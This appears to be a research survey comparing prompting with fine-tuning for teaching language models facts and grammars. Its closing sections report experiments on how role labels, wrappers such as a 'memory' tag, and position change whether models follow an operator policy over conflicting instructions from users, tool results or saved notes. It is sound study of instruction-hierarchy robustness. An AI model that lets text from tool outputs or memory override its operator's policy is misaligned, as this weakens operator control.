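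In the hierarchy, prompting was somewhat better than fine-tuning on rephrased facts and clearly better on reversals and syllogisms. Here, however, fine-tuning alone also reversed some facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on "eagles have wings", which gives it another way to infer "eagles are a type of bird". Prompting and fine-tuning both did poorly on the held-out categories, where prompting was barely better.

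A smaller experiment taught the model an invented variant of differentiation that turns $3x^2$ into $5x^4$. Prompting did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but it gained little from more examples, while fine-tuning kept improving. This contrast also matters for task examples such as strings from an invented grammar.

Open models have similar trouble combining facts from fine-tuning. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on 10 to 10,000 new facts and three Llama models on 1,000 each. The models recalled 98% to 100% of the facts. When trained on at least 100 facts, they correctly answered only 8% to 18% of the questions that required chaining facts.

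### Was the comparison fair?

The prompt instructed the model to use the documents, while fine-tuning included no equivalent instruction. This difference could explain some of the prompt's advantage.

When they prompted with the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues also included only one in eight documents, because the documents overlapped and the model did worse with longer contexts. An eightfold cut of 2,200 articles leaves 275. The prompt's lead on the hierarchy therefore cannot come from having more data. The cut was mostly a disadvantage for the prompt, though the shorter text may have been easier to use.

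The celebrity test has a more serious flaw. Guessing among its four names would score 25%, and the model scored close to that before fine-tuning. Afterwards it scored near zero because it consistently preferred wrong names that had been training targets, whatever the description. Likelihood scoring partly measured this preference, which could have hidden a weak association with the right name.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), a follow-up on Gemini 2.5 Flash, removed this flaw by having the model write its answers instead of scoring candidates. It also added training examples that asked for a random name from the dataset, with no description, so that every name could be a target. Fine-tuning still failed completely on reversals, even with 16 attempts per question. The failure to reverse therefore doesn't depend on the preference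 for trained names, though that preference can explain a score below chance.

The advantage of prompting over fine-tuning also depends on how well the model handles a long context. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some parts of the hierarchy, including syllogisms. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words substantially lowered accuracy when the text was in the prompt, which may also explain the weaker result on the invented comparisons.

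### The prediction that training leaves out

In the follow-up experiment, the model was trained to produce names, but never to produce a test celebrity's name from the description. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether that missing prediction matters. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on rows that contained each sentence twice, first with a part hidden and then complete. They computed the loss only on the complete copy. When the hidden part was the name, the model had to predict it from the description. The test facts still appeared only with the name first.

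This raised reversal accuracy from near zero to 45.0% on the celebrities and 16.7% on the invented comparisons. Hiding other parts of the sentence but never the name reduced accuracy to 0% on both. The name still counted toward the loss in that version, but the model could copy it from the first half of the row. Accuracy also fell to 0% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, from 86.4% and 60.2%, when training never required it to predict the name.

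The facts were in the weights in all of these runs, so storing facts in weights does not by itself prevent reversal. Part of the gap between the two routes comes from the training target. However, the successful models did not seem to derive the reverse from one stored fact. Their internal representations of a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, as if they had learned two separate associations.

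Earlier fixes are consistent with this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on one reversal test for GLM, a model pretrained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact. This also greatly improved performance on reversal tests.

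Even without a reversal, a fine-tuned model can fail to produce a fact that it has learned. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of the small open model Pythia-410M on the same set of capitals. One copy trained only on statements such as "The capital of X is Y," and the other trained on five wordings, including questions and commands. Both copies then trained on 1,000 new, invented capitals, written only as statements. Both could then complete "The capital of X is" for nearly every new fact. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a wording new to both, the statement-only copy scored 0% and the other scored 97.7%. The statement-only copy still scored 0% when it was trained four times as long on the new facts.

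Jang and colleagues showed that this copy had nevertheless stored the capitals. When they replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that "The capital of X is" produces, accuracy on the new wording rose from 0% to 96.3%. Practice in other wordings raised accuracy to 63.9% even when the practice sentences named the wrong capitals, so the model had learned a way of retrieving facts that did not depend on the facts it practiced with.

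*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a two-layer network trained from scratch. The network learned facts about 256 subjects but could not recall them from prompts that listed pairs, such as a landmark and its country. After fine-tuning on such lists for half of the subjects, it could also recall facts about the other half from these prompts.

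These failures complicate any comparison that uses only one wording for each question. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, the last few words before the answer mattered most, and adding 30 unrelated tokens before the request changed little. In a chat, the last tokens before the answer are the ones the template uses to mark the start of the assistant's turn. A model trained on plain documents and then questioned in a chat may therefore have the fact in its weights and still fail to retrieve it.

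### Training on in-context inferences

If ordinary training leaves out a needed prediction, the model can generate text that supplies it. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. With a local prompt, they gave the model one sentence at a time and asked for everything that followed from it, providing worked examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". With a global prompt, they gave it the full training set along with one document and asked what followed from that document given the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original training data plus the generated text.

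This brought fine-tuning close to the prompted model's score on the celebrities and improved its results on the other datasets. On many parts of the hierarchy, fine-tuning beat prompting, even though prompting had produced its training data. At test time, the prompted model had to find and combine the relevant facts while scoring an answer, without writing out intermediate steps. When generating training data, it could write out its inferences at length, and fine-tuning then trained the model directly on the conclusions.

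The extra text makes conclusions already implicit in the documents easier to use, though it adds no evidence about the invented world. In terms of Chlon and Huang's bound, the prompted model had a decoding loss that extra computation could recover. The eightfold cut probably helped too, since the global prompt contained the full training set and the test prompt did not.

The researchers also split the enlarged documents into single sentences and used each as a separate training example. When a document states a fact several ways, the earlier versions make the later ones easy to predict, so the later ones add little to the loss and the model learns little from them. After splitting, the model no longer sees the earlier versions when it predicts a later one. Splitting sometimes made results worse when the documents had no added inferences, so the plain fine-tuning baseline on the hierarchy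 used whole documents.

This repair taught the model particular conclusions, with no sign of a general ability to reverse what it learned. The local prompt demonstrates reversal, so the generated text can include the exact statements on the test. Chaudhry and colleagues think this is probably why the repair helped on strict reversals, which no other trained fact supports. They also trained the model on a second invented hierarchy without generating any inferences for it, and on that hierarchy it did no better than a model with ordinary fine-tuning.

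They had more success using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to train the model to reason in writing before it answered. On syllogisms, this did about as well as putting the documents in the prompt, and it carried over to the second hierarchy. On strict reversals, it beat plain fine-tuning but stayed well below prompting. When one question described a free-diver who had swum with the Kraken, the model went through the celebrities one by one, recalling each description and comparing it with the question. This is a rough way of computing the sum in Bayes' rule, and it fails if the model never lists the right name or misremembers a description.

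### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model without a text in its prompt to answer as it does with the text there. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the text $D$ in its prompt and keeps its weights $\theta$ fixed. Another copy, the student, receives only the question $x$, and training changes its weights $\theta'$. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, give an objective that reads, in the notation used so far,

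$$\min_{\theta'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p_\theta(y \mid D, x)\;\|\;p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)\,\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they match. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce $D$, whereas distillation trains the student on the answers that $D$ leads to. If $D$ says that Daphne Barrington directed a film and $x$ asks who directed it, the teacher's answer is her name, so the student learns to predict the name from the description.

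Training on in-context inferences is closely related. Expanding the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid D, x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid D, x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid D, x)}\big[\log p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Only the last term depends on the student, and it is the ordinary fine-tuning loss averaged over the teacher's answers. Fine-tuning on sampled answers therefore minimizes the same objective, using individual samples instead of the full distribution.

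Raw documents come without questions. Padmanabhan and colleagues handle this by cutting each document at sentence boundaries. The teacher predicts a sentence with the earlier sentences in its context, and the student learns to match those predictions without them. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this taught new material better than ordinary fine-tuning and did less damage to other skills. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered instruction-following scores by nearly 15 points and mathematics scores by over 25, while distillation lowered each by less than 5. (Synthetic document fine-tuning, which comes up later with false claims, keeps the ordinary loss and relies on many generated documents.)

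In these methods the student learns on text that it did not write, but at test time it has to continue its own. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore let the student write the answers during training, still without $D$. The teacher reads each answer with $D$ in its prompt, and training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;p_\theta(\cdot \mid D, x, y_{<t})\,\big]\right].$$

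The student's distribution now comes first in the divergence, which makes it a reverse KL, as opposed to the forward KL above.

On medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 59.4% with no system prompt and 66.4% with a system prompt optimized for the task. Distilling that prompt into the weights gave 71.0% with the older distillation method and 76.3% with on-policy distillation. But the distilled models also trained for 50 updates on other questions of the same kind, so these scores don't show that putting text in the weights works better than putting the same text in the prompt.

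### When on-policy training misses the fact

Ye and colleagues distilled two kinds of context, instructions and general lessons from earlier problems. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) found that on-policy training did worse than the older methods when the text contained facts the student could not guess. They trained models separately on each of 20 research papers, with ten passes over generated questions, then tested them without the paper. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with a reference answer.

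| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no paper in the prompt | 0.148 | 0.157 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.390 | 0.302 |
| Forward-KL distillation on teacher-written answers | 0.442 | 0.409 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on teacher-written answers | 0.485 | 0.373 |
| Adaptive mixture of teacher and student | 0.558 | 0.442 |
| No training, paper in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.701 |

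Cho and colleagues identify two causes. One is the reverse KL. If the student gives a token $a$ probability $p_a$ and the teacher gives it $q_a$, the gradient for the student's score of that token before the softmax is

$$p_a\left[\log\frac{p_a}{q_a} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right].$$

The factor $p_a$ makes the gradient tiny when the student gives the token a low probability, as it does with a new fact. With only two possible tokens, if the student gives the right one a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.99, the gradient is about −0.011. For the forward KL, the gradient is $p_a - q_a$, or about −0.989, which is roughly 86 times as large.

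The other cause is that the student writes the answers it trains on. Suppose the correct answer is the code ABCD and the student starts with X. It then learns how to continue from X and gets no practice continuing from A, AB or ABC. It has to get the first letter right before it can learn the second. In tests with random codes, on-policy training with the forward KL failed once the codes were longer than a few dozen tokens, while training on the correct text stayed near perfect.

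The adaptive method uses more of the teacher's tokens and more forward KL where the two models' predictions differ strongly. For Llama, it recovers about two thirds of the benefit of having the paper in the prompt, and for Qwen about half. All methods had a fixed amount of training, so the remaining gap doesn't necessarily reflect a limit on what the models can store.

How much a model learns from training on a text also depends on its starting weights. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, prepared Llama 3.2 1B so that one ordinary training step on a passage would have the same effect as putting the passage in the prompt. One step gave 47.3% accuracy on questions about text passages before this preparation and 58.6% after it, compared with 87.7% when the passage was in the prompt. Accuracy reached 72.0% when the step changed only a prepared LoRA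 adapter. Accuracy on reversed relations also improved substantially, but they remained harder to learn from one step than facts in the original order.

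## Strings from an invented grammar

Facts have meanings, and the prompts that worked so well with them also told the model to use the documents. Strings from an invented grammar remove both complications. A researcher can give a model several hundred strings of digits as plain text, with no roles or instructions, and then test whether it has learned the rules that generated them. Most models learn the grammar better from fine-tuning than from prompting, which is the opposite of the result for facts. Chat formatting can't explain this difference, because the test doesn't use any.

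### Conflicting results on ordinary tasks

Earlier comparisons on ordinary language tasks disagreed about whether in-context examples or fine-tuning works better, partly because many of them used a different model for each method. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that compared prompting GPT-3 with fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a model about 500 times smaller. Prompting handled unfamiliar data better, but the difference in model size could have been the reason.

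Mosbach and colleagues compared in-context examples with fine-tuning on the same seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and with the same number of examples, usually 16. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To test them on unfamiliar data, they used HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that judge by shared words alone. They fine-tuned for 40 epochs and repeated every test with ten random sets of examples.

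On data like the examples, fine-tuning and in-context examples scored about the same. On HANS, with examples from the RTE dataset, fine-tuning was 12 percentage points ahead at 6.7 billion parameters, 11 ahead at 13 billion and 2 behind at 30 billion. With examples from another dataset, MNLI, its leads at the same sizes were 9, 8 and 0 points. Results on a further task, recognizing paraphrases, did not show which method was better, since only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat always giving the more common answer.

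Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, found that prompting usually did better than fine-tuning on problems with a hidden shortcut, such as an arithmetic expression that multiplies several of its terms by zero. They either fine-tuned a model on 1,600 problems or put up to 32 in its prompt. On three of their four tasks, prompting did better with all seven models, once by 98.0% to 52.5%. On arithmetic, fine-tuning did better with four of the seven. However, they fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, or 200 updates of 8 problems each.

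Which method works better also depends on the kind of task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples. On data similar to its training data, the fine-tuned model usually did better than the original model with examples in its prompt. On unfamiliar data, it did worse at writing tasks such as summaries, but as well or better at classification.

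The number of examples also matters. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared the routes on 23 tasks that were hard for language models in 2022. The table gives average accuracy in percent for Gemma-2 27B, an open Google model.

| Examples available | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on prompts with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
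| 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| About 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

The extra examples did not improve the results of prompting, but they improved those of fine-tuning by ten points. The last column shows the two methods combined. The model was fine-tuned on prompts that contained worked examples, and its test prompts contained such examples too.

In another of their tasks, the model could not rely on meaning. It had to compute parity along a string of 20 zeros and ones, writing "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. Fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, while prompting barely reached 2% with 300.

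### Three conditions for a fair comparison

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting results to inconsistent experiments. It proposes that a fair comparison needs a precisely defined task, equal resources for both methods, and a score that is comparable between them. Ghosh, Das and colleagues argue that Yin and colleagues did not meet the resource requirement because one epoch of fine-tuning is too little. Other studies used different models or different numbers of examples for the two methods.

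Public datasets make it hard to define the task precisely, because a model may have seen the test questions in pretraining. On MNLI, a dataset from 2018, Qwen-2.5-7B did much better than other models with both in-context examples and fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a possible sign of contamination, though Qwen may just be a better model.

Ghosh and colleagues also fault Mosbach and colleagues for using a score that isn't comparable between in-context learning and fine-tuning. This criticism seems too strong. Mosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct when the model gave the right label a higher probability than the wrong one, and Ghosh and colleagues use almost the same criterion in their own check on MNLI.

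The main experiment used 18 open base models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each model received 1 to 1,024 strings, and the test used 1,024 new ones. Fine-tuning changed all the weights and ran for 50 epochs. For prompting, the researchers joined the strings with separators such as semicolons and presented the whole set 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

They report each route at its best epoch or best number of repetitions. The fine-tuning result is therefore the best of 50 and the prompting result the best of five, which may favor fine-tuning slightly. Both routes use the same data, but fine-tuning needs more computation before the test and prompting needs more during it.

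### One string and its probability

The strings come from six languages, which combine two grammars with three alphabets (digits, letters, and tokens that rarely occur in pretraining). A grammar of this kind is a set of rules, each of which replaces a symbol with other symbols or with tokens from the alphabet. Here is a small part of the first grammar, with its symbols renamed:

$$U \to Q\,R\,P \;\text{ or }\; R\,P\,Q$$

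$$P \to 3\,1 \;\text{ or }\; 1\,2\,3, \qquad Q \to 6\,5 \;\text{ or }\; 6\,4\,5, \qquad R \to 9\,8\,7 \;\text{ or }\; 8\,7$$

Each option has a probability of 1/2. Start with $U$ and choose $Q\,R\,P$. Then choose 6 5 for $Q$, 9 8 7 for $R$ and 3 1 for $P$. The result is

$$6\;5\;9\;8\;7\;3\;1, \qquad \text{with probability } \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16},$$

because it took four choices. Changing the final 1 to a 2 makes the string illegal. No sequence of choices puts a 2 after a 3, so the grammar gives the altered string a probability of zero.

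A complete string joins five or eight units like $U$, each with its own permitted orders. Generating a string of five units takes 23 choices, so its probability is $0.5^{23}$, or about one in 8.4 million. The grammar can produce about 4.2 million strings of that length alone, so a model that has only memorized 1,024 strings will do badly on new ones.

### Legal strings against altered ones

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a difference in average loss per token on new legal strings need not reflect knowledge of the language, because it could come from the models' different inputs or weights. A prompted model predicts each token using its original weights and has all the example strings in its input, while a fine-tuned model uses changed weights and has only the start of the new string. They also found that loss on illegal strings close to legal ones fell as the number of examples grew. A model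 that has only learned to expect digits in roughly the right proportions will predict both kinds of string better.

Their objection is weaker when both routes start from the same model. A lower loss on the same strings means better prediction, and Chlon and Huang compared GPT-2's two routes this way, by bits saved on new text. The loss alone doesn't show whether the model has learned the rules or only which tokens are common.

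To test whether the model had learned the rules, Ghosh and colleagues altered legal strings by adding, deleting or replacing one token at random, and used a parser to confirm that the results were illegal. They then checked whether the model gave legal strings a lower loss than altered ones, which they call a discriminative test. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen legal string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen illegal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

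Suppose three legal strings have losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, and three altered strings have losses of 1.1, 1.4 and 1.5. The legal string has the lower loss in eight of the nine possible legal–altered pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. If a long prompt added 0.5 to every loss, the AUC would stay the same, as it would after any equal shift in all losses. However, a route that made losses more erratic from string to string would still score worse.

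### How well each route learned the language

Fine-tuning on about 512 strings was enough to bring every model to an AUC above 0.99 on the first language. The median best epoch was 7.5 for the Llama-2 family, 12 for Opt and 37 for Llama-3, which supports the complaint about studies that stopped after one epoch.

Prompting varied much more from model to model. To include models with short context windows, Ghosh and colleagues ranked prompting ability using at most 32 strings.

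| Model family | Fine-tuning, average AUC over 1 to 1,024 strings | Prompting, average AUC with up to 32 strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Opt | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns cover different numbers of strings, so they show how much the families differ under each method but can't be used to compare fine-tuning with prompting. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning did better with most models, and its lead grew as the number increased. Prompting did almost as well with Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

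A longer prompt does not close the gap. Ghosh and colleagues gave up to 1,536 strings, or about 77,000 tokens, to models with long context windows. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving before that point, and their losses rose again near the limit. Repeating the same strings in the prompt also made prompting worse, whereas fine-tuning benefited from repeated passes.

In the Qwen, Pythia and Llama-2 families, the largest model performed best when prompted, but Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 12-billion-parameter one. Size predicted performance poorly across families, since the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked well above Llama-3.1-8B.

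The choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of grammar. With Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning beat prompting in all six languages, and its scores varied little. Prompting did worst with the rare tokens, even though the rules were the same as for digits. Changing the tokens would not affect a learner that relied only on the pattern.

*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) suggests a reason. It reports that transformers learn invented languages from a prompt using attention heads that match short sequences. Such a head finds where the last few tokens occurred earlier and predicts the token that followed them. After 9 8, for instance, it would find that the next digit was always 7 and predict 7. This works well for short pieces of a string but less well for the order of larger units. It may also work badly for tokens that were rare in pretraining and that the model therefore represents poorly.

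### Related languages

Ghosh and colleagues then tested the models on related languages without giving them any new strings. They made these languages by changing one to five rules of the original grammar, for example by turning 1 2 3 into 1 3 2. In-context learning and fine-tuning performed almost equally, and both did well only on the language with a single changed rule.

A low score here may not be a failure, because a model that has learned the original rules should find 1 3 2 unlikely, and nothing in its examples shows that the rule has changed. Ghosh and colleagues recommend prompting when the test language differs from the training language, because it leaves the model's general abilities intact. That may be good advice, but a tie between prompting and fine-tuning isn't evidence for it. In their own check on MNLI, fine-tuning did better even on text from unfamiliar genres. They attribute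 the different result to the vague boundary between genres, but the tie could also be specific to altered grammars.

### Similar scores from different learning

Prompting and fine-tuning can reach the same score and still differ in which strings they predict well. Ghosh and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between the two methods' losses on the same test strings. It was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the two methods handle the strings similarly at first and diverge as the model learns the language better.

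This decline in correlation could also occur because fine-tuning learns the grammar better than prompting does. If both had learned the grammar's exact probabilities, each string would have the same loss under both, and the correlation would be 1. But with many examples, fine-tuning separates legal from illegal strings almost perfectly, while prompting usually does worse.

A different experiment avoids this problem because its two routes were about equally accurate. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, each pair labelled with one of two meaningless words, "Baz" or "Rud". The correct label depended on which side of a straight line the pair fell on in the grid of possible pairs. Both routes used the same examples in the same order, up to 200 per label,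 and were tested on all 10,000 possible pairs.

Prompting and fine-tuning led to similar learning speeds but different mistakes. The prompted model leaned more strongly than the fine-tuned model toward a simpler rule based on which of the two numbers is larger. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the prompted model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the label that came next in the alternation. The fine-tuned model's activations for all pairs collapsed into two clusters, one for each label, while prompting preserved many more of the differences between inputs.

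### Recognizing a pattern and drawing an inference

Fine-tuning's success with grammars is compatible with its failure to reverse facts, because only the grammar test requires the kind of prediction practiced in training. The model learns to predict each token from the earlier ones in hundreds of strings that share the same few rules, and it does the same for a new legal string. Sentences that put the name first give it no such practice for the reversed question.

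A model can copy a fact from its prompt, but a new string from a grammar isn't in the prompt, so the model has to work out the rules from the examples while its weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning can instead adjust the weights over many passes. When Lampinen and colleagues used invented derivatives, extra examples helped fine-tuning more than prompting, which fits this account.

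## The same statement under different role labels

The grammar strings had no role labels. The experiments in this section move the same words from one role to another without changing the weights, so training cannot explain their results. The effects are large, but moving a text to another role usually also changes its position, the message boundaries around it or the words beside it, and these changes account for part of the apparent effect of the role.

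### A wrong sum in four roles

Language models often correct an error in someone else's text but leave the same error in their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found this "blind spot" in most of the models it tested. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind spot rate of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and that appending "Wait" removes most of it.

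Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether the role label causes the blind spot. They took a model's solution to a problem and inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as a "thought" in the assistant's turn. The model then continued for two turns, and they kept only the problems where it left the error uncorrected. Next they asked it to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. In the baseline, they added only this request. In the other conditions, they first repeated the wrong step byte for byte as a user message, as the output of a calculator tool, or as a system message inside a block tagged "memory". They also tried the user message with "Wait," in front.

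The experiment covered nine models and three kinds of problem (arithmetic, generated ordering puzzles and multiple-choice ordering puzzles) in 12 combinations, with 30 problems each. Another language model judged whether each answer explicitly identified the step as wrong. In ten of the 12 combinations, at least one external role significantly raised the percentage of answers that did so, and the best role raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase remained significant in nine combinations after a correction for the number of tests. The table shows how often two of the models identified the error, in percent.

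| Model and task | Audit request only | User message | User message with "Wait," | Calculator output | System memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, generated puzzles | 0.0 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |

The plain user message did better than "Wait," in all three rows. The memory block did best in seven combinations and the plain user message in five.

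The score counts whether the model names the error, not whether its final answer is right. With the audit request alone, Llama never named the error in arithmetic but still gave the correct final answer 70.0% of the time. With the memory block, it named the error far more often and was right 56.7% of the time. With the calculator output, it almost never named the error and was right 86.7% of the time. None of these differences in final accuracy was significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the step but have not learned to single out and reject a piece of their own reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B still named the error in at most 23.3% of cases when given general warnings, such as that its earlier thoughts might contain errors.

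They also ran the reverse test, giving Qwen2.5-72B wrong claims about problems it had solved correctly. It adopted a wrong claim 83.3% of the time when the claim was in its own thought, and at most 3.3% of the time when it had an external role. Adding a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true raised the rate for the memory block to 70.0%, so the wording of an instruction can outweigh the role.

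The two combinations without a significant gain had high baselines (66.7% and 76.7%). In a smaller test, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, named the error every time, whatever the role. All nine models in the main experiment date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models, which reason more, may show a smaller effect.

### Extra copies, wrappers and the word "memory"

The baseline contains the wrong step once, while every other condition repeats it just before the audit request. The repetition may itself point the model to the error, so comparisons among the external roles are cleaner than comparisons with the baseline. On arithmetic, Llama named the error in 60.0% of cases after a user message and 3.3% after calculator output. The extra copy can't explain that gap because both conditions have it, but the word "calculator" might explain some of it because it gives the model a reason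 to trust a sum.

For one combination of model and task, Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, Chen and colleagues added a second copy of the statement to the baseline as another thought. This raised the rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%, compared with 70.0% for the memory block, so repetition explains little of the gain here. But the added thought continued the assistant's turn, while the memory block started a new message, so the two conditions differ in more than role.

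On the same problems, they varied what surrounded the second copy.

| Second copy of the wrong step | Error named, % |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7 |
| In square brackets | 33.3 |
| After "NOTE:" | 36.7 |
| In a tag with no meaning and no role | 40.0 |
| System role, nonsense tag | 30.0 |
| System role, tag "note" | 50.0 |
| System role, tag "context" or "reference" | 53.3 |
| System role, tag "retrieved" | 63.3 |
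| System role, tag "memory" | 70.0 |

Chen and colleagues first attribute the 30-point gap between the meaningless tag and the memory block to the role. The nonsense tag's result contradicts this, because that tag also had the system role and did no better than a bare wrapper. A plain user message scored 43.3% on these problems, also close to the wrappers. For this model and task, separating the claim from the model's reasoning made some difference, the word "memory" made more, and the role by itself had no clear effect. With only 30 problems, a 10-point gap is three problems, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

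The word "memory" may still need the system role to work. It was tested in another role only by accident, because Gemma-3's chat template has no system role and turns system messages into user turns. The memory block and the plain user message both scored 96.7% on that model, which left little room for the word to improve the score. The same template drops tool messages, so Gemma-3 never received the calculator output and its score matched the baseline.

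### Position, role and label in conflicting instructions

When two instructions conflict, a model can follow only one, so its choices directly measure how much weight it gives each. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, point out that the source of an instruction determines its position, its role and how it reads. A system prompt, for example, comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy. To separate these three effects, they wrote 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five incompatible instructions. In one, each instruction asks for a different naming style for the fields of a data file, such as camelCase or snake_case. They tested 14 open models, most with reasoning both on and off, for 26 configurations in total. A program scored which instruction each reply followed.

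In the central test, an operator's policy conflicts with an instruction from the user, from a tool result or from a saved note. The policy appears either in a real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or as the same text in a user message. Both versions put it under the line "Operator policy for this deployment" or a similar label, and it comes before or after the other instruction. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the model followed the policy, excluding replies that followed neither instruction.

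| Model | System message, first | Labeled user text, first | System message, last | Labeled user text, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 9.9 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 15.0 | 27.6 | 62.8 | 65.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.9 | 67.9 | 87.6 | 54.2 |

On Qwen 3, the policy did better in the last position and worse in the real system message. Even when no system message was involved, the later of two instructions from the user, a tool or a note won 69% to 89% of the time on Qwen 3, but only 51% to 58% on gpt-oss. The role clearly mattered on gpt-oss-120b, where a developer message in the last position won 33 percentage points more often than the same words in a user message.

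Laddha and colleagues note that this fits OpenAI's training of gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. Such training follows a 2024 proposal for an "instruction hierarchy". The comparison doesn't prove that training caused the difference, because gpt-oss also has a different chat format and the family has only two models. The percentages also leave out replies in which gpt-oss asked a question or took no action. In a related test with the policy always first, gpt-oss-120b followed the policy in 75.7% of the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions, but in only 51.0% of all usable replies. For gpt-oss-20b the figures were 62.9% and 34.6%. The priority also weakened when Laddha and colleagues embedded each instruction in a longer, realistic document, such as a system prompt of about 200 words. The policy's win rate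 then fell by 30 points on gpt-oss-20b and 15 on gpt-oss-120b.

Stating an instruction's priority in words could work better than relying on its role. Laddha and colleagues gave instructions numbered priorities and told the model that lower numbers take precedence. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B followed this rule in 98.5% of the replies that favored one instruction over another, although an operator's policy in first position prevailed in only 34.7% of its conflicts with later instructions.

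### When a system message does worse than its own text

The real system message was weakest in tasks that required the model to choose a tool or a place to write a file. When the policy came first in these tasks, all 26 configurations followed it less often as a real system message than as the same labeled text in a user message, by 6 to 49 points. Even the two gpt-oss models showed drops of 11 and 14 points. In tasks about output format, no configuration showed a clear drop, and both gpt-oss models followed the policy more often when it was in the real system message.

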